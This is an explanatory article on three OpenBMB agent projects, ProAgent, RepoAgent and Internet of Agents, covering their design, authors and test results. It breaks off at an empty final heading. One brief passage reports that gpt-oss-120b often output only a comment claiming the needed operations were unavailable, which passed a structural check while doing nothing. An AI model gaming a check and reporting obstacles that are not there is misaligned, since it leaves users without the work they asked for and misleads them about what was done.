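# ProAgent, RepoAgent and Internet of Agents: three agent projects from OpenBMB

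## What are these three projects, and who built them?

ProAgent, RepoAgent and Internet of Agents (IoA) are three open-source systems built on large language models. OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source community with roots at Tsinghua University in Beijing, released them between November 2023 and July 2024. ProAgent builds and runs office workflows, RepoAgent writes documentation for software, and IoA lets programs from different developers form teams over a network.

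Ye, Cong and colleagues (2023) based ProAgent on robotic process automation (RPA), in which people design workflows from explicit rules to automate office tasks. A workflow is a fixed sequence of software operations, with branches and loops, that can run repeatedly. ProAgent writes the workflow from a request in plain language and uses language models for steps that no simple rule can handle, such as judging whether a line of business serves consumers or companies. Luo, Ye and colleagues (2024) designed RepoAgent to explain each class and function in a Python repository and to revise the explanation when a programmer changes the code. A repository is the full set of a software project's files with its history of changes. Chen, You and colleagues (2024) built Internet of Agents (IoA), which resembles a chat service. Agents use its central server to register a description of their skills, search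 for partners and open group chats to divide up a task.

### Agents, backend models and multi-agent frameworks

In this literature, an agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, calling tools and reading their results. A tool can be a search engine, a spreadsheet program, a calculator or a Python interpreter. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input.

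Many agents in 2023 followed a pattern called ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed in 2022. A ReAct agent alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result. Suppose someone asks which of a company's products lost money last month. The model first writes a thought that it needs the sales figures. It then writes an action, which calls a spreadsheet tool with the name of the file. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the rows, which are the observation. The model's next thought might be that the rows list revenue and costs separately, and its next action might be to call a calculator. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another call.

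Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, write one such cycle as a triple (t, a, o), for thought, action and observation, and a whole run as a list of triples:

τ = {(t₀, a₀, o₀), (t₁, a₁, o₁), …, (t_T, a_T, o_T)}

At each step the model produces the next thought and action from the instruction and the record of earlier steps. In Ye and colleagues' own system, the model receives the last few steps in full and the older ones as summaries, since a long run would otherwise fill its context window. This approach is flexible, but every step needs another call to the model, even in a job that has gone the same way a hundred times. Ye and colleagues cite this inefficiency as one argument for a reusable workflow that uses agents only where it needs them.

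The backend model is the language model that a system calls to do its reasoning and writing. Developers can often swap it without changing the rest of the system. Luo and colleagues ran RepoAgent with four backend models: OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4-0125, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. ProAgent used GPT-4. These models date from 2023 and early 2024. The scores in the three papers depend on them, and are therefore a poor guide to how the same designs would perform with a late-2026 model.

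A multi-agent framework is software in which several agents exchange messages to complete a task. IoA is a multi-agent framework that differs from others by targeting heterogeneous agents, which can have different developers, designs, tools or knowledge, or run on different machines.

RepoAgent fits the definition of an agent least well. In the 2024 paper, a conventional program analyses the code, decides the order of work, fills in a prompt for each class or function and sends it to the backend model. The model writes the documentation but does not choose its tools or next step. Luo and colleagues nonetheless treat documenting a whole repository as an agent task.

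### OpenBMB, the Tsinghua group and ModelBest

OpenBMB stands for Open Lab for Big Model Base. On GitHub, where it publishes its code, OpenBMB says its founders are the company ModelBest and TsinghuaNLP, the natural language processing group at Tsinghua University, and that it aims to build "foundation models and systems towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence). OpenBMB's *About Us* in the documentation for BMInf, one of its software packages, instead credits the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tsinghua University with founding and supporting the community, and lists the Tsinghua professor Zhiyuan Liu as its manager.

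The dates suggest how both versions came about. OpenBMB's GitHub account dates from 1 September 2021, according to *OpenBMB*, a profile on a site that ranks GitHub projects. ModelBest was founded in August 2022 as a spin-out from Tsinghua's language laboratory, according to Gasgoo's *ModelBest Completes New Financing Round of Hundreds of Millions of Yuan*, so it cannot have been involved at the start. Most likely it took over as second sponsor later, and OpenBMB then rewrote its description of itself.

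In practice the three overlap a good deal. Liu is a co-founder and the chief scientist of ModelBest as well as an associate professor at Tsinghua. Huadong Wang, whom the older OpenBMB page lists as a team member, gave a ModelBest affiliation on the ProAgent paper. ModelBest also uses OpenBMB to publish its main products, the MiniCPM models, which are small language models meant to run on phones, laptops and cars. A project under the OpenBMB name can therefore be university research, a company product or both. The three agent systems are closer to university research, since most of their authors gave a Tsinghua or other university affiliation.

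### The papers and their authors

| Project | First posted | Venue | Institutions besides Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | November 2023 | arXiv preprint | ModelBest, Renmin University of China, MIT, Carnegie Mellon |
| RepoAgent | February 2024 | EMNLP 2024, system demonstrations | Siemens, Renmin University of China |
| IoA | July 2024 | ICLR 2025 | Tencent, Peking University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications |

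EMNLP is one of the main conferences on language processing, and its demonstrations track is for working software. ICLR is a leading machine-learning conference. Judging by author counts, the industrial partners had small roles. ProAgent has one author from ModelBest, RepoAgent has two from Siemens, and IoA has one from Tencent.

Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun, both of Tsinghua, co-wrote all three papers, but they worked with two different teams. Yining Ye, Xin Cong, Yujia Qin, Yaxi Lu and Yankai Lin co-wrote the ProAgent and RepoAgent papers but not the Internet of Agents (IoA) paper. Counting Liu and Sun, seven of ProAgent's twelve authors also worked on RepoAgent. IoA's first author, Weize Chen, had worked on the group's research on conversations between agents.

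That research had already produced OpenBMB's best-known agent project, ChatDev, which dates from July 2023. A user describes an idea for a program in ordinary language, and several ChatDev agents write the software together. By April 2026, ChatDev had more than 31,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub. AgentVerse, from August 2023, is a toolkit for having a group of agents solve a task and for simulating how agents behave together. XAgent, also from 2023, is a general autonomous agent for complex tasks. XAgent's code was last changed on 31 December 2023, according to *OpenBMB のリポジトリ*, Good First Issue's list of the community's repositories.

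These projects share people, and sometimes code, with the three systems. Cong co-wrote ChatDev, and the RepoAgent paper uses ChatDev's repository as its worked example. Chen was first author of AgentVerse and also co-wrote ChatDev. Chen and colleagues included both AgentVerse and ChatDev among their examples when they criticized existing multi-agent frameworks. They wrote that most such frameworks accept only agents defined inside them, that nearly all run on a single device, and that programmers have mostly fixed in advance which agents talk to each other.

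Unrelated work is also called ProAgent. The most likely to cause confusion is a paper by Ceyao Zhang and colleagues, published at the AAAI conference in 2024, on agents that cooperate proactively with teammates. It has nothing to do with workflows or OpenBMB. The two are easy to mix up. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, which has Yining Ye among its core contributors, cites RepoAgent and Zhang's ProAgent, but not the ProAgent that Ye wrote.

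### What the authors built next

ProAgent and RepoAgent wrapped prompts and programs around models that others had trained. After 2024, the people behind them turned largely to training the model itself to act as an agent.

One group of them did this at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presented a model that looks at screenshots and operates a computer or phone by clicking and typing. Yujia Qin was by then at ByteDance, and Ye and Shizuo Tian, another ProAgent author, were interns there from Tsinghua. Shihao Liang of the RepoAgent team also worked on it.

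Qin and colleagues divide the history of such agents into stages, beginning with rule-based systems such as RPA. Agent frameworks came next, in which experts write prompts and workflows around a general model such as GPT-4. These were followed by "native" agent models, which learn perception, reasoning, memory and action together from data. Qin and colleagues argue that frameworks are quick to build for a particular job but tend to fail on unfamiliar tasks, because their designers must foresee what will happen. ProAgent closely fits this description of a framework, since it uses GPT-4 and a fixed set of operations for building a workflow. Qin and colleagues concede that native models are hard to train, because training requires records of people's complete working sessions, including their reasoning, and hardly anyone had collected such records.

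Their first results supported the argument only modestly. On OSWorld, a test of tasks on real desktop software, the largest UI-TARS model scored 24.6 with a limit of 50 steps, against 22.0 for Anthropic's Claude. UI-TARS-2, from September 2025, is stronger evidence, scoring 47.5 on the same test. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks and, as with the first UI-TARS, on filtered runs from the model itself. The core contributors to UI-TARS-2 include Ye, Qin, Liang and a Qinyu Luo, possibly RepoAgent's first author, who has the same name.

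The colleagues who stayed with OpenBMB took the same direction with much smaller models. OpenBMB describes AgentCPM as a series of open-source agents that Tsinghua's language group, Renmin University, ModelBest and the OpenBMB community develop together. In *AgentCPM-GUI*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to operate phone apps in Chinese and English. Seven of RepoAgent's thirteen authors co-wrote that paper with seven ModelBest employees. The series also includes AgentCPM-Report, which does research and writes a report on it.

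The best documented member is a model of 4 billion parameters that searches the web to answer hard questions. Haotian Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCPM-Explore*, started from a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and ran into three difficulties that larger models tolerate better:

- When they trained it on example runs by a stronger model, it lost general abilities. They therefore merged the trained weights with the original ones.
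- In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from whether its final answer was right, it drew wrong lessons from failures that were not due to its reasoning. They excluded runs that had failed because of network faults or formatting errors, and failed runs so long that nobody could say where they went wrong.
- Long web pages confused it. A second model now summarises each page first, and the agent learns through training to ask that model for what it needs.

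The resulting model answered 63.9% of the text-only questions in GAIA, a test of general assistants that the IoA team had also used in 2024. The merged model had scored 60.1% before reinforcement learning, so it already had most of this ability. In the same comparison, GPT-5 scored 76.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.2%, which makes 63.9% a strong result for such a small model. The abstract of *AgentCPM-Explore* gives a much higher figure, 97.09%, but this counts a question as solved if any of 64 attempts is correct. A user who asks once, or who can't tell which of 64 answers is right, can expect the lower figure. The developers conclude that the model can often find a right answer but cannot do so reliably, and they name choosing between possible paths as the problem to work on.

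By late 2026 OpenBMB was also training its general-purpose small models for agent work. On 7 September 2026 it released MiniCPM5-2B, a 2.5-billion-parameter model for phones and laptops, according to KOCPC's *OpenBMB open-sources MiniCPM5-2B* (2026). It also released 500,000 training samples for agents, which OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 2B* describes as a way to improve agents that run on the user's own device. eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* compares the model with Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model from Alibaba, and its results as a programming agent are mixed. MiniCPM5-2B scored 46.4 to Qwen3.5-4B's 33.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software. It scored lower on the harder SWE-bench Pro, by 14.4 to 28.2, and on Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a command line, by 8.6 to 25.8.

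## How does ProAgent build and run workflows, and how well was it tested?

RPA software imitates a person's clicks and typing, or calls other programs directly. According to Ye and colleagues, it is limited because people must design every workflow and the finished workflow cannot make judgements while it runs.

ProAgent is a working version of agentic process automation (APA), which the paper proposes as an alternative to robotic process automation. In APA, an agent writes the workflow in ordinary code, except where the process needs judgement. It places other agents in those parts, and they run only when execution reaches them.

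### The workflow language

RPA platforms usually show a workflow as a diagram, with a box for each software operation and arrows for the order. Ye and colleagues considered diagrams a poor format for language models, which have learned from large amounts of code. ProAgent therefore writes its workflows in JSON and Python. JSON, a text format that gives every value a name, carries data between operations, and Python sets their order.

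Each operation, such as reading a spreadsheet or sending an email, becomes a Python function called an action. Its parameters and return value hold the JSON data. Because every value has a fixed name, the next action can read the field it needs without help from a model. Workflows use Python's `if` statements for branches and its `for` and `while` statements for loops. A function called `mainWorkflow` combines the actions. The Python interpreter starts there and runs line by line until the function returns. One workflow can also call another.

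Two special functions bring in a language model:

- `DataAgent(task, input)` takes an instruction in plain language and some data, and returns new data. It starts a ReAct agent, so it may take several steps before it answers. Writing a report is a typical use.
- `ControlAgent(task, input, options)` takes a criterion in plain language, some data and a list of possible branches, and returns one of the branches. It replaces the condition that a programmer would normally write in an `if` statement.

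### How ProAgent writes a workflow

ProAgent treats construction as a coding task. GPT-4 works through it with four operations, which it can repeat:

1. `action_define` chooses an action to add to the workflow.
2. `action_implement` turns that action into a Python function. It first settles the format of the input and output, then writes the code.
3. `workflow_implement` writes `mainWorkflow`, which puts the actions in order.
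4. `task_submit` ends the construction.

Ye and colleagues added three aids. The first is function calling, a GPT-4 feature that makes the model return a function's name and arguments in a set format, so the surrounding program can carry out each reply as a building step. The second is chain of thought, in which GPT-4 must accompany every function with a comment on its purpose and a plan for what to do next. The third is testing during construction, in which ProAgent runs single functions or the whole workflow before submitting anything. Ye and colleagues did not switch off any of these aids to see how much each contributes.

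### Why a workflow should cost less than an agent

Suppose a job has ten steps, two of which need judgement, and a company runs it on 1,000 records. An agent that decides every step makes at least 10,000 calls to a model. A workflow makes at least 2,000, plus the calls needed to build it once. More generally, take a job with n steps, of which k need judgement, and a workflow that took C calls to build. If each of these steps takes one call, the workflow makes fewer calls than the agent once the number of records m is large enough:

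C + km < nm, or m > C / (n − k)

So building a workflow may take more model calls than it saves on a one-off job, but it should save calls overall on a monthly job over a long spreadsheet. The actual saving could be smaller, since a `DataAgent` can make several calls for a single step. Ye and colleagues report no call counts, running times or costs.

A later paper, *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), presents ARTIC, a program that translates a written procedure into a workflow of small agent steps. For most of the procedures studied, translation cost less than $3 on average and typically took under five minutes. Each agent in the translated workflow read 63% less text than a single agent following the original procedure. But the workflow uses several agents, so its total cost could be higher than the single agent's.

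### The business-lines example

Ye and colleagues tried ProAgent on n8n, an open-source platform where people build workflows by connecting apps, using a request they wrote themselves. In the request, a manager has a Google spreadsheet of business lines, each with a short description. If a line sells to consumers, the workflow should post its profit on Slack, a workplace chat service. If it sells to companies, the workflow should write a report with suggestions and email it to the manager responsible.

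ProAgent built a workflow with seven nodes, including one `DataAgent` and one `ControlAgent`. In simplified form, with invented names for the ordinary actions, the logic is:

```python
def mainWorkflow(web_request):
    for line in read_google_sheet(web_request):
        kind = ControlAgent(
            task="Does this business line serve consumers or companies?",
            input=line,
            options=["consumers", "companies"])
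        if kind == "consumers":
            send_slack(line["profit"])
        else:
            report = DataAgent(
                task="Report on this line's profit and suggest improvements",
                input=line)
            send_gmail(line["manager_email"], report)
```

Only two of these steps call a model. Reading the sheet, looping over its rows and sending the messages are ordinary code.

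The paper shows two runs of the workflow. In one, the business line was enterprise resource planning software, which organizations use for accounting, procurement and similar work. `ControlAgent` classed it as a service for companies, and `DataAgent` wrote an email. In the other, the business line was an online marketplace. `ControlAgent` classed it as a consumer business, and the workflow posted on Slack that business line 9 had a profit of −$3,500.

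Both classifications are right, but the email is harder to judge. It reports revenue of $50,000 for the month and "overwhelmingly positive" feedback, especially from larger corporations. The description that Ye and colleagues quote includes neither. The workflow found a profit figure for the marketplace, so the spreadsheet clearly held more than descriptions, and GPT-4 either took the feedback from another column or invented it. The quoted email also reports revenue, although the request was about profit, and it contains no suggestions.

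The marketplace was an easy case. Ye and colleagues say the system relied on keywords such as "products" and "purchase", which would describe a wholesaler just as well.

The whole test was one request, one workflow and two executions. Ye and colleagues report no success rate and no comparison with a human designer, an RPA product or a ReAct agent. They call the work a proof of concept, which is fair. It shows that GPT-4 in 2023 could, at least once, write a working workflow and put the model calls in sensible places. We don't know how often ProAgent would succeed on other requests. But in the notes published with the code, Ye and colleagues write that it sometimes misunderstood the problem, so after the paper they added a function that lets it ask a person for help.

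### Automation bias and the role of people

Ye and colleagues warn that their approach could worsen automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's decision even when they disagree with it. Researchers had already observed this bias in doctors who use decision-support software. Ye and colleagues expect agents to make it worse because people are used to trusting rule-based workflows, which behave the same way every time, and may extend that trust to a language model whose output is sometimes made up.

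The ProAgent paper proposes leaving people the work that depends on intuition, experience and creativity, and says automation should raise productivity without replacing people entirely. It does not explain how to tell which processes need human oversight, leaving that to future work. Its example has no approval step before the email goes out.

Few public workflows include a human approval step either. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 published n8n workflows that use language models. In 26.5% of them, a model's output could reach an outside service, such as email or a database, unchecked. Another 41.8% had some intermediate logic, such as a condition or a parser. Only 2.8% asked a person for approval first. Many of these workflows are templates and demonstrations, so companies' private workflows may have more checks.

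The same survey suggests that ProAgent's mixture of fixed steps and model calls has become common. Models most often came between two pieces of conventional logic, and their most common jobs were writing text and extracting information. Tang and colleagues did not examine whether people or agents had designed the workflows.

### Later research on generated workflows

*WorkflowLLM* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that shares some authors with ProAgent, also addresses the problem of writing the workflow. It credits ProAgent with introducing the concept of APA and argues that existing models could handle only small workflows. It cites the ProAgent paper for an average of 6.1 actions per workflow with GPT-4, but that paper's text contains no such average. *WorkflowLLM*'s own figure for real workflows, an average of 70.4 actions, is better founded because it comes from workflows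 collected from Apple Shortcuts, an app for automating tasks on Apple devices.

Fan and colleagues converted these shortcuts into Python-like code, much as ProAgent does, and added synthetic examples for a total of 106,763. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this collection. The trained model passed 76.9% of tests on new requests, compared with 67.5% for GPT-4o when given one worked example and 67.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With unfamiliar software operations, the trained model's score fell to 70.4%, still ahead of both.

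These scores are less reliable than they look. Fan and colleagues gave every model the correct list of operations, so no model had to search for them. They also never ran the workflows, and instead had a language model read the code and judge whether it roughly met the request. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 81.2% of a sample.

*Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Zhejiang University and Tencent that cites ProAgent, did test workflows by running them. The researchers asked 15 models to build workflows for Dify, a platform similar to n8n, and to revise them as the user's requirements changed. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced a valid workflow for 80.2% of requests but got the right result in only 60.2% of test cases. Most models did worse with each round of changes.

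Zhong and colleagues also tried a system that checks a workflow, repairs common errors and makes up to five attempts. This resembles ProAgent's testing during construction. The system raised the share of correct results by 4.8 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for GPT-5.2, but it also gave the models extra guidance, so testing may account for only part of the gain.

The gap between a valid workflow and a useful one was wider in a commercial product. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) tested IBM's tool for building IT workflows from plain language. Generating the variables, main steps and nested steps separately, instead of all at once, raised the share of structurally valid workflows from 31.5–82.8%, depending on the model, to 74.1–97.8%. Yet the best model satisfied only 55.2% of the requests, as judged by a language model.

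The model with the most valid workflows, gpt-oss-120b, satisfied just 6.9%. It often produced only a comment that the necessary operations were unavailable, which passed the structural check but did nothing. Wrenn and colleagues conclude that a person should review each workflow before it runs. They tested six small or mid-sized models, and stronger ones might well do better.

The most direct test of ProAgent's central idea comes from Xu and colleagues. They gave 488 tasks from 11 kinds of work to agents in several forms. One was the written procedure itself, which the agent had to follow. Another was Python code with calls to a language model, written by a coding agent, which is close to what ProAgent produces. Averaged over the 11 kinds of work, the results for three models were:

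| Form of the procedure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Written text | 46–62% |
| Python code with model calls | 72–73% |
| ARTIC workflow | 82–85% |

Turning a procedure into code helped on average, but not always. In a medical task that involved assigning patients to the right care programme, the agent solved 8–12% of cases with the Python version, 36–48% with the written text and 76–88% with ARTIC. ARTIC limits each step to the data that step needs, splits up complicated decisions, and checks the translation against the original procedure.

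ARTIC was also far more consistent. It got about 72% of cases right in all ten runs of the medical task, against 16% for the text. It helped less when the judgement itself was difficult, such as deciding whether a mismatch in a company's details was a typo or a sign of fraud. A `ControlAgent` would have the same problem, because a well-placed model call can still return the wrong answer.

This concern still applies to stronger models. *BizAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on long business tasks and requires them to reach the goal, follow the prescribed process and respect all restrictions. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 64.0%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 61.3%. GPT-6 Sol's score fell to 40.0% in the three-run reliability test.

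### What became of the code and the name

OpenBMB created the ProAgent repository on 3 November 2023 and last changed it on 27 December, according to a November 2024 record on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. As of that record, it had 779 stars and 12 open issues. The code depends on an old version of OpenAI's software library and was written for an older n8n, so Ye and colleagues warned that it might not work with newer releases. They included a recording of the business-lines example, which users can replay without installing n8n.

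The name "agentic process automation" has lasted longer than the ProAgent software, but its use by other companies is weak evidence that ProAgent influenced them. *Agentic Process Automation (APA)*, a page from the agent software vendor XenonStack, credits the 2023 paper with the idea. It also notes that the paper contains no quantitative evaluation, and advises customers to start by having a person approve every output. Laiye (2026), an automation vendor, published a white paper on "Agentic Process Automation" that promises ten times as many people building automations, but the shared phrase doesn't show that Laiye took anything from ProAgent. Wrenn and colleagues describe an IBM product that does much of what ProAgent set out to do, and do not cite ProAgent.

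## How does RepoAgent document a whole codebase, and how good is the result?

RepoAgent writes a separate page of documentation for each class and function in a codebase. This is a narrower task than ProAgent's, and researchers have tested RepoAgent much more. Luo and colleagues cite a field study which found that programmers spend about 58% of their time working out what code does. Programmers often have little documentation to help them. In *DocAgent*, Yang, Simoulin and colleagues (2025) examined 164 popular Python repositories created in 2025 and found documentation for only 27% of the classes, functions and methods.

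Luo and colleagues saw three faults in earlier documentation generators. The tools summarised each piece of code in isolation, so the summaries were vague about its role in the program. They gave little guidance on how to use the code, such as sample inputs or warnings about likely mistakes. They also didn't update the documentation when the code changed.

### From source files to pages

RepoAgent first analyses the code without running it. It skips non-Python files and parses the rest to extract every class and function, with its name, parameters and source code. It then arranges them in a project tree, with the repository as the root, directories and files as branches, and each class or function under the file that contains it.

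RepoAgent then uses Jedi, an open-source library for analysing Python, to find which pieces of code refer to each other. If function A uses function B, A is the caller and B is the callee. When RepoAgent writes a function's page, the callees help explain what the function does, and the callers provide real examples of how to use it.

RepoAgent also uses these links to document callees before callers, so that the model can read the finished page for B when it writes the page for A. No such order exists if A and B call each other. RepoAgent ignores these loops because Luo and colleagues believe most of them are bugs. This belief is doubtful, since programmers often write functions that call each other on purpose. DocAgent, a later documentation system by Yang and colleagues at Meta, treats the functions in a loop as a single unit when it sets the order.

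For each class or function, RepoAgent fills in a prompt with the source code, its position in the project tree and the code of its callers and callees. The backend model must return five parts:

- a sentence on what the code does
- a list of parameters
- a detailed description
- notes on use
- an example of the output, if the code returns a value

Adding the callees' finished pages to the prompt is optional, because it costs more. Without them, RepoAgent may not follow the callee-first order. RepoAgent also prompts the model to avoid speculation and write in a "deterministic tone". This makes the pages easier to read, but a wrong guess will sound as certain as a fact. RepoAgent formats the pages for GitBook, a tool that displays them as a website.

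### An example from AutoGPT

The paper prints a full prompt for `ask_user`, a function in the agent program AutoGPT. In simplified form, the function is:

```python
def ask_user(question):
    print(question)
    reply = clean_input()
    return "The user's answer: " + reply
```

Most of what `ask_user` does happens in `clean_input`, the function it calls. Depending on the settings, `clean_input` may let a plugin answer in the user's place. Otherwise it waits for the user to type something, and closes AutoGPT if the user presses Ctrl+C. A tool given only the code of `ask_user` would miss this behavior. RepoAgent had already documented `clean_input`, so it could include both that page and the code in the prompt for `ask_user`.

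The same prompt wrongly lists a function called `execute_step` as a caller of `ask_user` and includes more than 100 lines of its code. `execute_step` only checks whether a command is named `ask_user` and never calls the function. Jedi finds references of any kind, and RepoAgent's prompt describes them all as calls, which could lead the model to write something false.

### When RepoAgent updates a page

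RepoAgent can run as a pre-commit hook, a script that the version-control program Git starts just before it records a change. The hook rewrites the affected pages and adds them to the same commit. RepoAgent rewrites the page for a class or function in three cases:

- Its own source code has changed.
- Code that used to refer to it no longer does.
- New code refers to it.

Luo and colleagues deliberately left out a fourth case, in which a change to a callee would refresh its caller's page. They cite the dependency inversion principle of software design, under which high-level code should not depend on the details of low-level code.

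This exception can leave a page out of date. Suppose the page for `ask_user` has a warning that pressing Ctrl+C closes AutoGPT, and a programmer then edits `clean_input` so that Ctrl+C returns an empty reply instead. RepoAgent rewrites the page for `clean_input` but leaves the old warning on the page for `ask_user`, because neither the code of `ask_user` nor the list of functions that refer to it has changed. The two pages contradict each other until someone edits `ask_user` or changes which code refers to it.

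The design principle is a weak defence of the exception. Even in well-designed code, a function can behave differently when a function it calls does, and RepoAgent gives the model details of the called function to write about. A better argument, which Luo and colleagues do not make, is that without the exception, a change to a widely used function could mean rewriting hundreds of pages.

Luo and colleagues show an example update in ChatDev but did not test whether pages stay accurate as a project changes. A 2025 survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, credits RepoAgent's automatic maintenance with helping to keep documentation accurate, though the RepoAgent paper has no measurements to support that.

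### The original tests

The most favourable result comes from a blind preference test. Luo and colleagues took 150 classes and functions from each of two libraries, Transformers and LlamaIndex, and paired RepoAgent's documentation with the human-written version. Evaluators preferred RepoAgent's in 105 pairs (70%) for Transformers and 137 (91%) for LlamaIndex.

Three evaluators each judged 50 pairs per library. Each pair had only one judge, so there is no way to tell how often the evaluators would have agreed. The criteria included accuracy and clarity, but also thorough coverage and plenty of examples, which favour long text. RepoAgent's pages are typically 400 to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Human documentation is usually much shorter. In 62% of the repositories that Yang and colleagues examined, it averaged 30 words or fewer per item. RepoAgent's fixed headings may also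 have revealed which text was RepoAgent's. The test is decent evidence that people like RepoAgent's fuller pages, but weaker evidence that the pages are correct.

A second test measured how many of a function's callers and callees each method could identify, using 180 classes and functions from nine repositories. RepoAgent did best, but its model already had the answers, because the answer key came from the same Jedi analysis that RepoAgent puts in its prompts. One rival method gave the model only the function's own code, which cannot show what calls it. Another gave the model up to 128,000 tokens of code, but the model found only some of the links, and fewer as the amount of code grew. This suggests that models of early 2024 needed help to find such links.

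The third test checked whether the model listed a function's parameters correctly. On ChatDev, the accuracy was:

| Backend model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.70 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.54 |

GPT-4 scored at least 0.95 on all nine repositories. However, a function's parameters appear in its first line, and RepoAgent's parser had already extracted them. Luo and colleagues used that extracted list as the answer key, so RepoAgent could have copied it without using a model. The test did not check whether the descriptions of the parameters were right.

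RepoAgent used about 4.1 million input tokens and 0.9 million output tokens with GPT-4 to document AutoGPT, which has 1,488 classes and functions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo Preview* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the same as the launch price in DailyAI's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4 Turbo with knowledge up to April 2023* (2023). At those rates, the first full set of documentation cost about $68, or less than five cents per class or function, not counting later updates.

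At least one of the paper's token counts is not credible. For another project, MetaGPT, the GPT-4 count works out to 131 input tokens per class or function, which is shorter than RepoAgent's standard instructions alone.

### Limits and "Chat With Repo"

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that RepoAgent works only on Python because it relies on Jedi. They also say that people may need to review and correct its pages, although the Git hook commits new pages without waiting for review. Researchers had no agreed way to measure documentation quality and no standard set of good human-written examples. RepoAgent mostly uses models run by outside providers, so a company would have to send its private code to those providers.

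The paper also presents a prototype called "Chat With Repo", which answers questions about a codebase. It searches RepoAgent's pages by meaning and by keyword, finds the matching source code, and gives a model the pages, the matching code, related code and the directory tree. In the paper's example, someone asks how to make a ChatDev function track changes. The model's answer copies the data before the update and compares the two versions afterwards, but leaves the update itself as a placeholder. Luo and colleagues did not test the prototype, but they hoped to extend it to writing unit tests, debugging and developing new features.

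### How later systems compare

Other researchers have since run RepoAgent with newer models and compared it with later systems.

DocAgent keeps the callee-first order but divides the writing among several agents. One decides what information is needed, another finds it, a third writes the page and a fourth checks it. Yang and colleagues did not compare DocAgent with RepoAgent, but they tested the order that both systems use. With GPT-4o mini and a sample of 50 items, 94.6% of the code names that DocAgent mentioned existed in the repository, compared with 86.8% when it worked in random order.

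The best independent evidence for RepoAgent comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*. Instead of asking a model to rate the documentation, they asked models to answer questions with its help. The models had to decide whether a repository had a certain feature, name the files that implement it and fill in missing technical details. Wang and colleagues used 480 features from 12 repositories. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the documentation for every automated system except DeepWiki, a commercial product that does not let users choose the model. The results with Gemini 2.5 Pro answering, and the largest amount of documentation, were:

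| Documentation | Feature present? (balanced accuracy, %) | Right files (F1, %) | Missing details (exact match, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 31.6 | 19.7 |
| DeepWiki | 56.1 | 57.3 | 26.4 |
| AutoDoc | 60.8 | 64.7 | 27.1 |
| Human-written | 63.0 | 68.2 | 28.1 |
| DocAgent | 63.1 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| RepoAgent | 69.5 | 71.1 | 30.1 |

Guessing would score 50% in the first column. F1 combines precision (the share of named files that were right) with recall (the share of right files that the model named). RepoAgent came first on all three tasks, but its pages supplied fewer than a third of the missing details. Wang and colleagues think it beat DocAgent because it puts callers and callees directly into the prompt, while DocAgent depends on an agent to look them up. That is plausible, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

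Wang and colleagues also gave the documentation to SWE-Agent, a system that repairs software faults. It fixed 25 of 57 faults without documentation, 30 with RepoAgent's, 28 with either DocAgent's or AutoDoc's, and 27 with DeepWiki's. This is a more practical test, since SWE-Agent could already search the code itself, but differences of two or three faults could easily be due to chance.

RepoAgent did less well in a comparison by Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Your Trace*. Their system, MemDocAgent, uses one agent for the whole repository and stores its earlier pages and findings in a shared memory. It also writes overviews of directories and of the repository, which RepoAgent does not. They tested the systems on 20 Python repositories, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the backend model, the scores out of 1 were:

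| System | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt with direct dependencies | 0.741 | 0.617 |
| RepoAgent | 0.850 | 0.449 |
| DocAgent | 0.831 | 0.671 |
| CodeWiki | 0.653 | 0.708 |
| MemDocAgent | 0.952 | 0.800 |

RepoAgent was second for truthfulness and last for helpfulness, behind even the simple prompt. Its format may be part of the reason, since the judge rated a required set of sections and RepoAgent's pages contained only 55.5% of them. Ratings by a model can also miss differences. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model gave full marks to both RepoAgent's documentation and a version written without any context. A model could then fill in all four missing details using RepoAgent's version, but none using the other.

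Bae and colleagues also tested the documentation without ratings. They deleted the bodies of 564 functions, asked models to rewrite them from the documentation and ran the code to see if it worked. MemDocAgent's documentation again gave the best results. Overall, RepoAgent's design compared well with the 2025 systems, at least for answering detailed questions, but MemDocAgent appears to be better.

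CodeWiki, also in the table, explains whole modules and draws diagrams of how they fit together. It supports seven programming languages, while RepoAgent supports only Python. In *CodeWiki*, Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues (2025) compared their own tool with DeepWiki in a test based on the official documentation of seven projects. CodeWiki averaged 68.8% and DeepWiki 64.1%, although DeepWiki did better on the C and C++ projects. The researchers left out RepoAgent because it writes a separate page for each function, which they considered would make a numerical comparison unfair.

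### Do later systems keep pages up to date?

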